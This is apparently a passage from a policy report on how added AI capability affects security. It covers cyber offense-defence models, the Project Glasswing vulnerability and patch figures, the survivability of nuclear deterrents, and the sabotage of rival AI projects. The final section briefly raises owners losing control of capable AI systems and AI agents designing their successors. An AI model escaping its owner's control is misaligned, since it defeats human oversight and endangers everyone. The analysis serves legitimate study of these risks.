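Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a simple model of a ground invasion. An attacker can strike at any of ten points along a border and needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. With two units of force on each side, 1.2 units get through. With five on each side, none do, because the defender can hold every point strongly enough. Four conditions are together enough to produce this kind of scaling:

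- A point that the defender fully covers is safe, or nearly so.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can exploit points that the defender covers poorly.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, but achieves something if it succeeds at even one point.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of success. On average, 3 missiles get through in an attack of 10, and 30 in an attack of 100. The damage keeps growing even though the defender matches every missile, and the defender also faces a poor cost-exchange ratio. To stop the damage from growing, the ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, but they would interfere with each other long before they were that dense.

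Drones might form such a wall. Defending drones can hover in one place, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn, so a large enough swarm might cover all the airspace around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered this plausible but far from certain. If swarms can do this, increasing their size would favour the attacker at first and might later favour the defender.

### Defences that attackers learn to beat

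A defender's methods also give the attacker something to study. If a bank uses AI to recognise fraudulent emails, criminals can use AI to write emails that it doesn't recognise. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, includes this adaptation in a version of the ratio-form contest success function. The probability of a breach is

q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

Here q₀ is the probability before either side adds AI, d is the defender's investment, and s is how much useful information the defender's systems collect. The attacker's investment, a, increases h, the strength of attacks, and reduces δ, the effectiveness of each unit of defence.

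Bono's arms-race ratio, R, divides the effect of the attacker's next unit on the probability of a breach by the effect of the defender's:

R = h′(1 + δds) / (hδs) + |δ′|d / δ

The first term comes from stronger attacks. The second, the "erosion premium", is the attacker's gain from making existing defences less effective. It is proportional to d, so the defender's own spending increases it. The table gives an example for an attacker who has invested one unit, with q₀ = 50%, s = 1, h = √(1 + a) and δ = 1/(1 + a/2). The effects are in percentage points per unit.

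| Defender's investment | Probability of a breach | Effect of attacker's next unit | Effect of defender's next unit | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | +6.1 | −16.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 46% | +9.5 | −9.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 32% | +10.3 | −4.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 16% | +7.1 | −1.1 | 6.2 |

The defender's first three units raise the attacker's return from 6.1 points to 10.3, which gives the attacker a reason to invest more. If the attacker couldn't erode the defences, its return would have fallen to 5.4 points. A ratio above one means that the defender would be worse off if both sides added another unit. It doesn't mean that the earlier spending was a mistake, since a defender with ten units is much safer than one with none.

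Bono argues that sharing information about threats can do more than further spending. Consider an organisation with N separate systems to protect, such as email, laptops and cloud servers, and a security team that has to divide its attention between them. Let γ be the share of what it learns on one system that also helps protect the others. Before either side has invested in AI, the ratio is

R₀ = αN / (δ₀s[1 + γ(N − 1)])

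where α is the initial value of h′ and δ₀ that of δ. If R₀ is 0.5 for a single system, it is 50 for a hundred systems that share nothing. With γ at 0.1 it falls to 4.6, and with full sharing it returns to 0.5. To get from 50 to 4.6 without sharing, the organisation would need about 11 times as much capacity to process warnings.

According to Bono, an organisation's private defence works partly by diverting attackers to other organisations. This is worth paying for to the firm's owner, but it adds little to the country's security. A shared warning protects everyone who receives it, but the firm that provides it gets only a small part of the benefit, so firms share too few warnings. A government might therefore add more security by paying for a good warning system than by subsidising each firm's defences.

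This last step is an analogy that Bono didn't derive from the model. The model also treats sharing as free, and its results depend on how thinly defenders must spread their attention. If AI can process warnings from a hundred systems almost as easily as from one, sharing matters less. Sharing also doesn't prevent the initial break-in when customers install infected software from a compromised supplier, as happened with SolarWinds.

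### Separate budgets for discovery and repair

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) separates two kinds of spending that the other models combine. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits first and the other responds. Here the defender chooses a discovery rate, m, at which it finds and removes flaws before anyone exploits them, and a repair rate, μ, at which it ends successful attacks. The attacker then decides how hard to search for flaws. The paper is about attacks on AI systems, but the game would work the same way for ordinary software.

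The attacker's incentive is θ, which equals its gain per day of access multiplied by its search productivity and divided by the cost of its effort. When it responds as well as it can, the probability of a compromise is

p = 1 − √(mμ / θ)

The attacker gives up when mμ reaches θ. Repair helps deter attacks because a break-in that lasts an hour is worth less to the attacker than one that lasts a month.

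Deterrence can still cost more than it saves. Let κ and η be the prices of one more unit of discovery and of repair, L the defender's loss per day of compromise, and m₀ its existing discovery rate. If the defender's existing rates don't already deter the attacker, paying for deterrence is worthwhile only if

κ ≤ L / (2θ) or η ≤ Lm₀² / (2θ²)

The prices of discovery and repair determine which of five policies the defender should choose: add nothing, add only discovery, add only repair, add both while attacks continue, or add just enough to deter. In Majumdar and Chavan's main example, both rates start at 1, θ is 4 and L is 8. The price of discovery is 1.5 throughout the table. They worked out the case where repair costs 2, and the other rows follow from their formulas.

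| Price of repair | Best discovery rate | Best repair rate | Probability of compromise | Expected time compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new spending | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 1.15 | 33% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.63 | 33% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.24 | 25% | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 0 |

When the price of repair falls from 4 to 2, the defender buys faster repair and less discovery. The probability of compromise stays at one third, but break-ins end sooner, so counting break-ins would miss the benefit of cheaper repair. The probability starts to fall again only when repair becomes so cheap that the defender adds no discovery.

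If AI makes searching cheaper for everyone and halves the attacker's costs, θ doubles. The discovery condition for deterrence then requires a price half as high, which the defender gets if its own search costs have also halved. But the repair condition requires a price a quarter as high, which cheaper searching does not provide. AI that speeds up searching on both sides therefore brings the defender no closer to deterrence unless it also makes repair much cheaper.

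### Project Glasswing

Evidence from 2026 suggests that finding software flaws has become much easier and that repair has not kept up. In April, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search their software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the participants and Anthropic found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about a month. Several participants said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The project later added about 150 more organisations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

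Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, the model had flagged 6,202 possible flaws that it rated high or critical severity. People had checked 1,752 and confirmed that 1,587 were real, including 1,094 that were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, including 175 it sent unchecked at their request, and knew of fixes for 75.

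The table shows how the totals for flaws of all severities changed over the next five months. The May figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as recorded by Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

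Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and learned of about 23 patches a week. In May it gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Many were overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

The first reason no longer explains much, because by November every flaw reported before the end of May had been known for over five months. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those flaws would still have no known patch. Anthropic says serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average, but this figure presumably excludes flaws that nobody has patched.

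Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that maintainers had patched so few flaws and suspected that something was wrong with the data. He also objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Anthropic now publishes findings once their disclosure period ends, so outsiders can check some of them. Maintainers may have patched so few partly because many of the flaws are minor. By May, they had patched 14% of the serious flaws and about 2% of the rest, so they seem to have been working on the serious ones first.

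Companies that repair their own code were much faster. Customers of another Anthropic product, Claude Security, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this was largely because they didn't have to go through volunteers and a disclosure process. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release. AI can evidently write many of the patches, but open-source projects lack people with the authority and time to check and release them.

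Large software makers are also disclosing many more flaws. Epoch AI found a spike across 21 of them, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, and thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of it. But the number of flaws found can't show how many are left. Firefox had hundreds that Opus 4.6 missed, and a better model may find hundreds that Mythos Preview missed.

### When repair can't keep up

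A limit on repair changes Garfinkel and Dafoe's result. In their model, a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. If the defender can instead fix only three of the ten flaws, however many it finds, the attacker has 1.6, 3.5, 5.6 and 7 usable flaws when each side spends 2, 5, 8 and 10 units of effort. The number of usable flaws no longer falls at higher levels of effort, so growth in AI on both sides helps only the attacker.

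New flaws make defence harder still. If programmers add ten flaws a month and defenders fix a fifth of the existing ones each month, the total settles at 50. If AI doubles the share that defenders fix, the total falls to 25, but it returns to 50 if AI also doubles the number of new flaws. Fixes can also introduce flaws. If one fix in five adds a new flaw, 100 fixes reduce the total by only 80. Garfinkel and Dafoe's favourable long-run result depends on defenders finding most flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

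More compute may not shorten every repair. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, reviewed nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and concluded that AI's effects are too varied for a single answer. One of the attacker's advantages is that defence has to be reliable. An attacker whose program crashes can try again, but a hospital that installs a faulty update may lose equipment it needs that day, so it has good reason to test the update first, even if AI wrote it in a minute.

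### Organisations that fall behind

A patch protects only those who install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) uses the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that rely on old software, have few security staff and install updates late. It cites British government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Publishing a patch can temporarily put late installers at greater risk, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes.

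Murphy and Stone think weak defences used to be a fairly reasonable gamble, because attacks took skill and vulnerable firms far outnumbered the people able to attack them. In Ebel and Mitra's model, a firm whose data is worth $8,000 to an attacker needs no defence if each attempt costs $10,000. If AI reduces the cost to $1,000, the firm is safe only when each attempt has less than about a 12% chance of success. The firm may not learn that its situation has changed until someone attacks it.

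Murphy and Stone conclude that offensive-then-defensive scaling doesn't describe such firms, because it assumes that defenders invest as the threat grows. Many firms increase their spending only after a damaging attack. Even then, they have little reason to count their customers' losses, because they are rarely liable for them. A firm could follow Gordon and Loeb's rule exactly and still spend too little for the country's security.

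### Where the next dollar should go

Most defenders are now held up less by finding flaws than by confirming that they are real, fixing them and getting the fixes installed. The weakest step varies between defenders. Mozilla fixed what it found, so it may still gain a good deal from a better model or a longer search. Open-source projects mainly need people to review and release patches. A firm that is behind on updates would gain little from either kind of help until it installs the updates that already exist.

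A government can decide where to spend next by checking where fixes for software flaws are delayed. If confirmed flaws are waiting longer and longer for a patch, the next dollar should go to repair, for example by paying maintainers or building systems that test patches automatically. If patches exist but users haven't installed them, the money should go to updates that install themselves. Paying to find more flaws is worthwhile when both backlogs are small.

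A single repair can also fix several flaws. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, each search finds one of 100 flaws at random, and a defender who fixes them one by one needs about 519 searches on average to fix them all. If the flaws belong to ten families of ten, and each repair removes a whole family, the average falls to about 29. Rewriting a program to make a common type of mistake impossible may therefore add more security than finding and patching hundreds of examples of it.

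At the rate of patching between May and November, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 flaws on Anthropic's list, even if nobody reported another. A thousand more reports would add about ten months. Unless the new flaws are worse than those already on the list, the compute used to find them adds almost nothing to security.

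## AI and the survival of nuclear retaliatory forces

In cyber defence, AI adds security gradually, and a shortage of people to repair software often limits the gain. In an all-out war with a nuclear-armed rival, however, extra AI capability adds little to the security of the country with the AI lead as long as the rival can still destroy cities after absorbing any attack, because winning the fighting wouldn't prevent retaliation. This limit would disappear if AI let that country destroy, disable or intercept all of the rival's nuclear weapons.

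Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that nuclear retaliation will probably continue to cap the security a state can gain from more AI capability. They noted that the United States has little leverage over Russia on matters Russia considers vital, even though the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. The political scientist James Fearon agrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the research centre Perry World House. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks the cap could fail by the mid-2030s, because AI could make the sensors and weapons needed to destroy retaliatory forces far cheaper.

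### Ten submarines

Suppose a rival has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a chance p of finding and destroying each one. If the ten outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is p^10.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Average number that survive | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 99.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 65% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10% |
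| 99.9% | 0.01 | 1% |

If an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, raising that chance from zero to 50% destroys half the fleet on average but gives only a 0.1% chance of destroying all ten. Raising it from 90% to 99% increases the chance of destroying all ten from 35% to 90%. Better tracking therefore brings almost no benefit until it is very good if the attacker can't accept any retaliation. An attacker who only wants to reduce the damage benefits steadily, because each extra percentage point destroys another tenth of a submarine on average.

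One surviving submarine may be enough to deter. Winter-Levy said that a submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. At 100 kilotons each, they would count as about 43 of McNamara's one-megaton warheads. That is far fewer than McNamara's 400, but well above the ten bombs on ten cities that Bundy thought would be a disaster beyond history.

The 65% figure is correct only if each submarine's survival is independent of the others', which is unlikely in practice. Suppose the attacker relies on one new detection method that has a 90% chance of exposing every submarine and a 10% chance of exposing none. Each submarine still faces a 90% risk, but the chance that any survive falls from 65% to 10%. If the method fails, all ten survive. In a milder case, the attacker destroys each submarine with 99% probability in good conditions, which occur 80% of the time, and with 54% probability in bad ones.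 The average risk to each submarine is still 90%, but the chance that at least one survives is 28%.

Correlation therefore makes a perfect strike more likely, but it also makes a failed strike worse for the attacker. The defender has a reason to avoid shared weaknesses. In the Cold War, Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to reach the open ocean through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. At times the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine, according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. American submarines had neither weakness. Cote (2019) argues that whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where.

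An attacker can also wait to strike until it is tracking every submarine at once. If it tracks each of ten submarines 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will be tracking all ten about 35% of the time. But waiting works only if the attacker can tell real submarines from decoys.

### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies mainly listen for low-frequency sound to find submarines. Submarines have become quieter, and shipping has made the oceans noisier. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) notes that nuclear submarines have such trouble detecting each other that they occasionally collide.

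Stefanick argues that better signal processing can't fully make up for quieter submarines, because a system that misses fewer of them also raises more false alarms. Suppose ten submarines are in 30 million square kilometres of ocean, which a surveillance system divides into 300,000 squares, each ten kilometres across, and checks once a day. If it wrongly reports a submarine in one of every 1,000 squares, it produces about 300 false contacts a day. A better algorithm can reduce that number, but it can't recover a sound that noise has drowned out before it reaches the sensor.

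An attacker could also add sensors. If an underwater drone could hear a quiet submarine five kilometres away, covering the same area would take about 380,000 drones. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the range, so a 10% fall in range would require 23% more drones. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that climate change is shortening acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas it studied.

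At $100,000 each, 380,000 drones would cost $38 billion, not counting replacements and communications. A superpower could pay that, so cost alone may not protect submarines if AI makes drones cheap. But China and Russia keep their missile submarines close to home, where many of the drones would be within reach of ships, aircraft and mines. The defender can also use its own sensors to find the drones, or mislead them by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Fearon notes that, in an extreme case, a country could put its submarines in a large lake, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

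Stefanick expects new technology to protect missile submarines more than it threatens them, and to leave them reliable for at least 20 years. American attack submarines have long been the most potent threat to Chinese and Russian missile submarines, but the United States had only 50 attack submarines in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) described the Chinese navy's build-up as arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea power since the Cold War.

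*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, improved detection, and the gain was incremental. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

Others expect much faster change. Asia Times reports a prediction that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, and Chinese claims that a surveillance system could cut submarines' chance of survival to 5%. Even with a 5% chance each, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of ten submarines survived, if the outcomes were independent. *Transparent Oceans?*, a study from the Australian National University, looked ahead to the 2050s and warned that countering detection might become impossible.

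The best argument for a breakthrough in detecting submarines is that AI could help invent new sensors as well as analyse data from existing ones. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, and the last of the United States' 12 planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. One possible advance is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea.

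Pimpale proposes satellites that use radar to spot the wakes of moving submarines, and others that use lasers to detect submarines up to 200 metres down, even when they are stationary. But radar reveals wakes only in certain conditions, the lasers need clear weather, and Pimpale accepts that only underwater drones could follow a submarine consistently. Sanchez's conclusion therefore fits existing technologies better, but it doesn't rule out Pruet and colleagues' scenario, in which AI research produces new ones.

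### Tracking mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks that move between tunnels, bridges and other hiding places. AI seems well suited to finding these trucks. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and pictures of the launchers China parades in public could help train the AI. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) argued that such technology was giving the United States and others a growing ability to attack these forces.

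A truck can drive away after it is spotted and before a weapon arrives, so the attacker has to cover the whole area it could have reached. If the truck moves at speed v and the warheads land at time t after the last sighting, that area is π(vt)². The table assumes open country and warheads that each destroy any truck within an area of 50 square kilometres.

| Truck's speed | Time since last sighting | Area to cover | Warheads needed |
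|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 60 minutes | 5,000 km² | 100 |
| 40 km/h | 30 minutes | 1,300 km² | 25 |
| 40 km/h | 10 minutes | 140 km² | 3 |
| 80 km/h | 30 minutes | 5,000 km² | 100 |

If analysts take 30 minutes to recognise a truck and the missile flies for another 30, AI that recognises the truck instantly cuts the number of warheads needed to destroy it from 100 to 25. More compute can't reduce that number further, because the truck can still move during the missile's flight. An attacker would still need 2,500 warheads to destroy 100 trucks, far more than the 1,550 that New START allowed the United States to deploy. Pimpale points out that submarines could fire missiles on low trajectories that cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which would reduce the total to 300. Weapons that could change course in flight would also help, as long as something kept the truck in view.

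The truck's owner can respond cheaply. Doubling the truck's speed quadruples the area it could be in, and adding three convincing decoys for each truck would raise the number of warheads needed from 300 to 1,200. Thomas MacDonald's MIT thesis, *Hide and Seek*, found that tracking by space-based radar is vulnerable to countermeasures that are cheap or already available. His *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* also argues that other scholars underestimate how well mobile missiles can survive because they implicitly assume that crews will operate them badly.

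The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* argues the opposite. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and optical satellites can identify what the radar finds, so a missile truck's crew has to hide from both at once. A tunnel hides the truck from both, but the truck must come out to fire. A large country that takes hiding seriously probably still has the advantage, but a small one with few roads and tunnels has much less of one.

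### Attacking command systems

An attacker could stop the order to retaliate from reaching weapons crews, without attacking the weapons themselves. Extra compute could help most directly here, because AI has become much better at finding software flaws and combining them into attacks. Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, though perhaps only by delaying a response while other weapons carry out the rest of the attack.

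The American system for nuclear command and communications has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and ground stations. Some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground, which AI can't make easier to destroy. States use separate networks with different software, and some equipment isn't digital. Fearon thinks the obvious countermeasure is to isolate critical systems more strictly from outside networks and to use printed tables of random codes. Both measures cost little compared with new submarines.

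Testing is another obstacle, because an attacker can't rehearse on a rival's real command system. The rival might detect the attempt and take it for the start of a war. OpenAI's models repeatedly broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest practice network, but they could fail there without consequences. To practice safely, an attacker has to build a copy of the rival's system, which will be only as accurate as the attacker's intelligence about some of the most secret networks in the world.

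Even a successful attack on commanders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that the captain opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be gone. Cutting communications to prevent a launch could therefore cause one.

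### Intercepting what is left

After a first strike, the attacker's missile defences would have to stop only the few missiles that survived. AI could help the defences predict trajectories and tell warheads from decoys in the half-hour or less before impact. But the software would need reliable data on the rival's decoys, and the rival can hide them or run misleading missile tests.

Pimpale mainly argues that AI could reverse the cost-exchange ratio, for example by cutting the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000 while a missile still costs $1 million. The article cites the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28–48% of their spending and administration another 21–22%, and AI could do much of this work.

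These accounts don't show that costs could fall tenfold. Even if AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies would still have the other 31–51% of their costs, so total costs would fall only by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold fall, production costs would also have to drop by 70–80%. Pimpale gives some reason to expect part of this drop, citing a satellite instrument that sells for over $100,000 but contains parts worth perhaps a few thousand.

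If costs fell tenfold, the cost-exchange ratio of Golden Dome's space layer would drop from about 72:1 to about 7:1, which would still put the defender at a disadvantage. But enough satellites to engage ten missiles would then cost about $72 billion over 20 years, a reasonable price if a first strike could reliably leave only ten.

Strikes on a nuclear force and defences against the surviving warheads reinforce each other. If a strike destroyed 95% of a rival's 600 warheads and defences stopped 90% of the rest, an average of three would get through, even though neither capability is close to perfect. The rival could still deliver bombs in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a range of thousands of miles, and a state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance.

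### Whether a partial success is worth having

Before the recent advances in AI, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate weapons and better sensors were making it harder for states to protect their nuclear arsenals by hardening or hiding them. The Belfer Center's summary of their work estimates that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance now. If each shot is independent, an attacker would have needed 49 warheads for a 99% chance of destroying one silo in 1985 and needs two now. For 200 silos, the requirement falls from 9,800 warheads to 400.

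Silos are also the easiest targets to find, and their owner can fire the missiles before the attack lands. The figures therefore provide strong evidence that silos are vulnerable but little evidence about submarines. Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its ability to destroy nuclear forces and avoid reducing its arsenal.

American policy has long aimed at damage limitation, the goal of Kent's 1964 study. Its supporters think there is a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and that a president who expected to lose fewer cities could make more credible threats. According to Winter-Levy, most academics who study deterrence reply that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be worth little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States.

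Saving 18 cities would plainly be worth a great deal once a war had begun, but it is harder to judge whether having the capability makes war more likely. Both sides could accept the same estimates of how many weapons would survive and still disagree about this. In *Counterforce Revisited*, Fetter and Glaser (2005) thought that planning for damage limitation against a small nuclear force might be worthwhile under narrow conditions. But they warned that using it to support a more assertive foreign policy would unjustifiably raise the probability of nuclear war. In 2016 they advised the United States not to pursue damage limitation against China, whose force was becoming larger and harder to destroy.

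Fearon doubts that any leader could trust an estimate of a disarming strike's chance of success. The strike would consist of thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together. If 1,000 of them were essential and each had a 99.9% chance of working, the chance of all 1,000 working would be about 37%. Backup systems would improve the odds, but AI couldn't replace the data that a full rehearsal would provide.

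Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI will also help the side that is hiding. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist expects AI to make military deception more effective and to act as a "fog of war machine". Geist also thinks it may be impossible for any computer to find every weapon by combining data from many sensors. Winter-Levy hesitates to go that far, but the argument that AI helps the hiding side doesn't depend on this claim, as long as adding a decoy costs less than ruling one out.

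The evidence therefore suggests that the retaliatory forces of the United States and Russia would survive, as would China's if it keeps investing. States with few weapons and less money to hide them are more vulnerable, as Lieber and Press also conclude. A rival's AI lead could erode the cap for these states well before it threatened a larger power.

### How a threatened rival responds

A state that fears losing its deterrent will act before it knows whether the fear is justified. It can build more warheads and decoys, disperse its launchers, let lower-ranking officers order a launch, or prepare to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack. In 2023 the Pentagon expected China to have at least 1,500 warheads by 2035 (Lieber and Press, 2023, *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*). If China had 1,500 warheads, a strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave 75,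 compared with 30 if it had 600.

Some responses create new dangers. Trucks that drive faster have more accidents, and officers who can launch without orders may do so by mistake. Further investment can therefore make the pursuer less secure long before its programme works.

Suppose a country starts a ten-year programme that would eventually reduce its deaths in a nuclear war by 90%. Without the programme, a war would kill 100 million of its people and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is 100,000 lives a year. While the country builds the programme, its rival prepares to launch on warning, which raises the yearly chance of war to 0.3% and adds 2 million expected deaths over the ten years. Even if the programme then works and the chance of war returns to 0.1%, it would save 90,000 expected lives a year and take about 22 years to make up for the added deaths.

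A rival's belief that a disarming strike is possible matters as much as the capability to carry one out. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that fear of such a strike could lead a state to attack first even if the strike was technically impossible. That attack could also be sabotage of the leading state's AI projects.

Lieber and Press reply that restraint would achieve little, because the United States needs the same sensors and precise weapons for conventional war and will build them anyway. The objection is serious because a rival can't easily tell whether a satellite is meant for conventional war or for targeting its nuclear forces. But the United States could limit systems it doesn't need for conventional war, such as a network for tracking missile submarines in their home waters.

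Rapid AI progress could make the problem worse. A rival can see new satellites or drones being deployed and respond before there are thousands of them, but it may not notice that software has become much better at analysing data the leader already collects. If AI improves faster than rivals can adapt, their forces may be vulnerable for a time. The leader would probably remain cautious even after a technical breakthrough, because its armed forces would have to change their plans and its president would have to believe an untested claim.

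### What retaliation doesn't deter

The cap applies to invasion and other threats that a nuclear state would risk its cities to resist. Fearon, like Kroenig, sees a crisis over lesser stakes as a contest in taking risks, and compares it to an auction. The side that cares more can win even with weaker forces. But warheads don't help a state that cares too little to run those risks, so an AI lead could still decide a fight over marginal territory.

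Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, suggests that China might simply claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave the United States to decide whether to resist. American nuclear weapons and better AI models are poorly suited to countering such a move. Ferguson thinks fear of the American AI lead could prompt China to make it, which would threaten the supply of advanced chips on which the lead depends.

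Most cyberattacks, economic pressure and propaganda fall below the threshold for nuclear retaliation. AI may make all three more effective, though states have had little success using them to force nuclear-armed opponents to give up something vital. States without nuclear weapons cannot limit an opponent's advantage by threatening nuclear retaliation, so they depend on an ally's promise of protection or on conventional defences. For them, a neighbour's AI lead could matter as much as a larger army did before 1945.

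Retaliation is also a weak deterrent against people who have no territory to lose, and being able to destroy any rival doesn't protect a state from attackers it can't identify. Fearon expects the most worrying effect of advanced AI to be that it helps individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons.

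## AI capability that endangers its owner

A rival that fears an AI programme threatens its deterrent has a reason to stop that programme. Even without a rival's involvement, the owner may lose control of its AI systems, or the systems may find a weakness in something that the owner depends on as much as its enemies do. In all three cases, the marginal security return can turn negative while the AI keeps getting more capable.

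### Sabotage by a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that states will sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. If the rival lost control of a vastly capable AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate everyone else. Either way, other states would want to act before the project finished. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and describe a ladder of increasingly drastic steps:

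1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as degrading training runs or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Broader hostilities, such as attacking many data centres at once or threatening things unrelated to AI.

Sabotaging a data centre seems much cheaper than protecting it. If a state buried one, construction would take three to five times as long, total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.

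Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff already exists but needs maintenance. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, and they think today's superpowers should likewise agree not to fortify data centres. They also want each side to know that the other is ready to sabotage its AI projects, and which steps would come first. Data centres should be far from cities, they argue, and smugglers shouldn't be able to supply chips to reckless governments. States also need a way to tell an AI project meant to achieve dominance from an ordinary commercial service.

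A simple rule shows how extra capability could provoke an attack. Let p be the chance, in the rival's view, that the project will end in its subjugation, L the loss it would then suffer, and E the expected cost of sabotage, including retaliation. The rival attacks when

p · L > E

If L is ten times E, the rival attacks once p passes 10%. Adding compute that raises p from 4% to 8% doesn't provoke an attack, but adding more that raises it to 12% may. The owner can't see p or the threshold, so it may get little warning that the next addition is dangerous.

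The rival may find it just as hard to know when to act, because AI capability grows in small steps and is harder to recognize than a nuclear explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI agents that design their own successors, because even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. But American labs already use AI for a growing share of their research, and no single event marks the point at which AI begins to design its successors. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to define thresholds and announce them in advance. That would help, but governments would have to revise the thresholds as AI changed.

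Poor visibility into AI projects makes mistakes likely. Suppose that one in 20 large AI projects is a bid for dominance and that a spy agency classifies projects correctly 90% of the time. Out of 200 projects, it would correctly flag nine of the ten real bids and wrongly flag 19 ordinary projects. If it sabotaged everything it flagged, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit ordinary projects.

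Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. They suggest, as a speculative but increasingly plausible idea, that an AI inspector could examine a site's code and report only whether it complied. This would avoid exposing secrets, which is what makes dual-use inspections so hard to accept. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, partly because nobody could verify it, although their own system would work much better with verification. Unlike a treaty, which must satisfy both sides, sabotage requires only one state's judgement, which makes it easier to start and also easier to get wrong.

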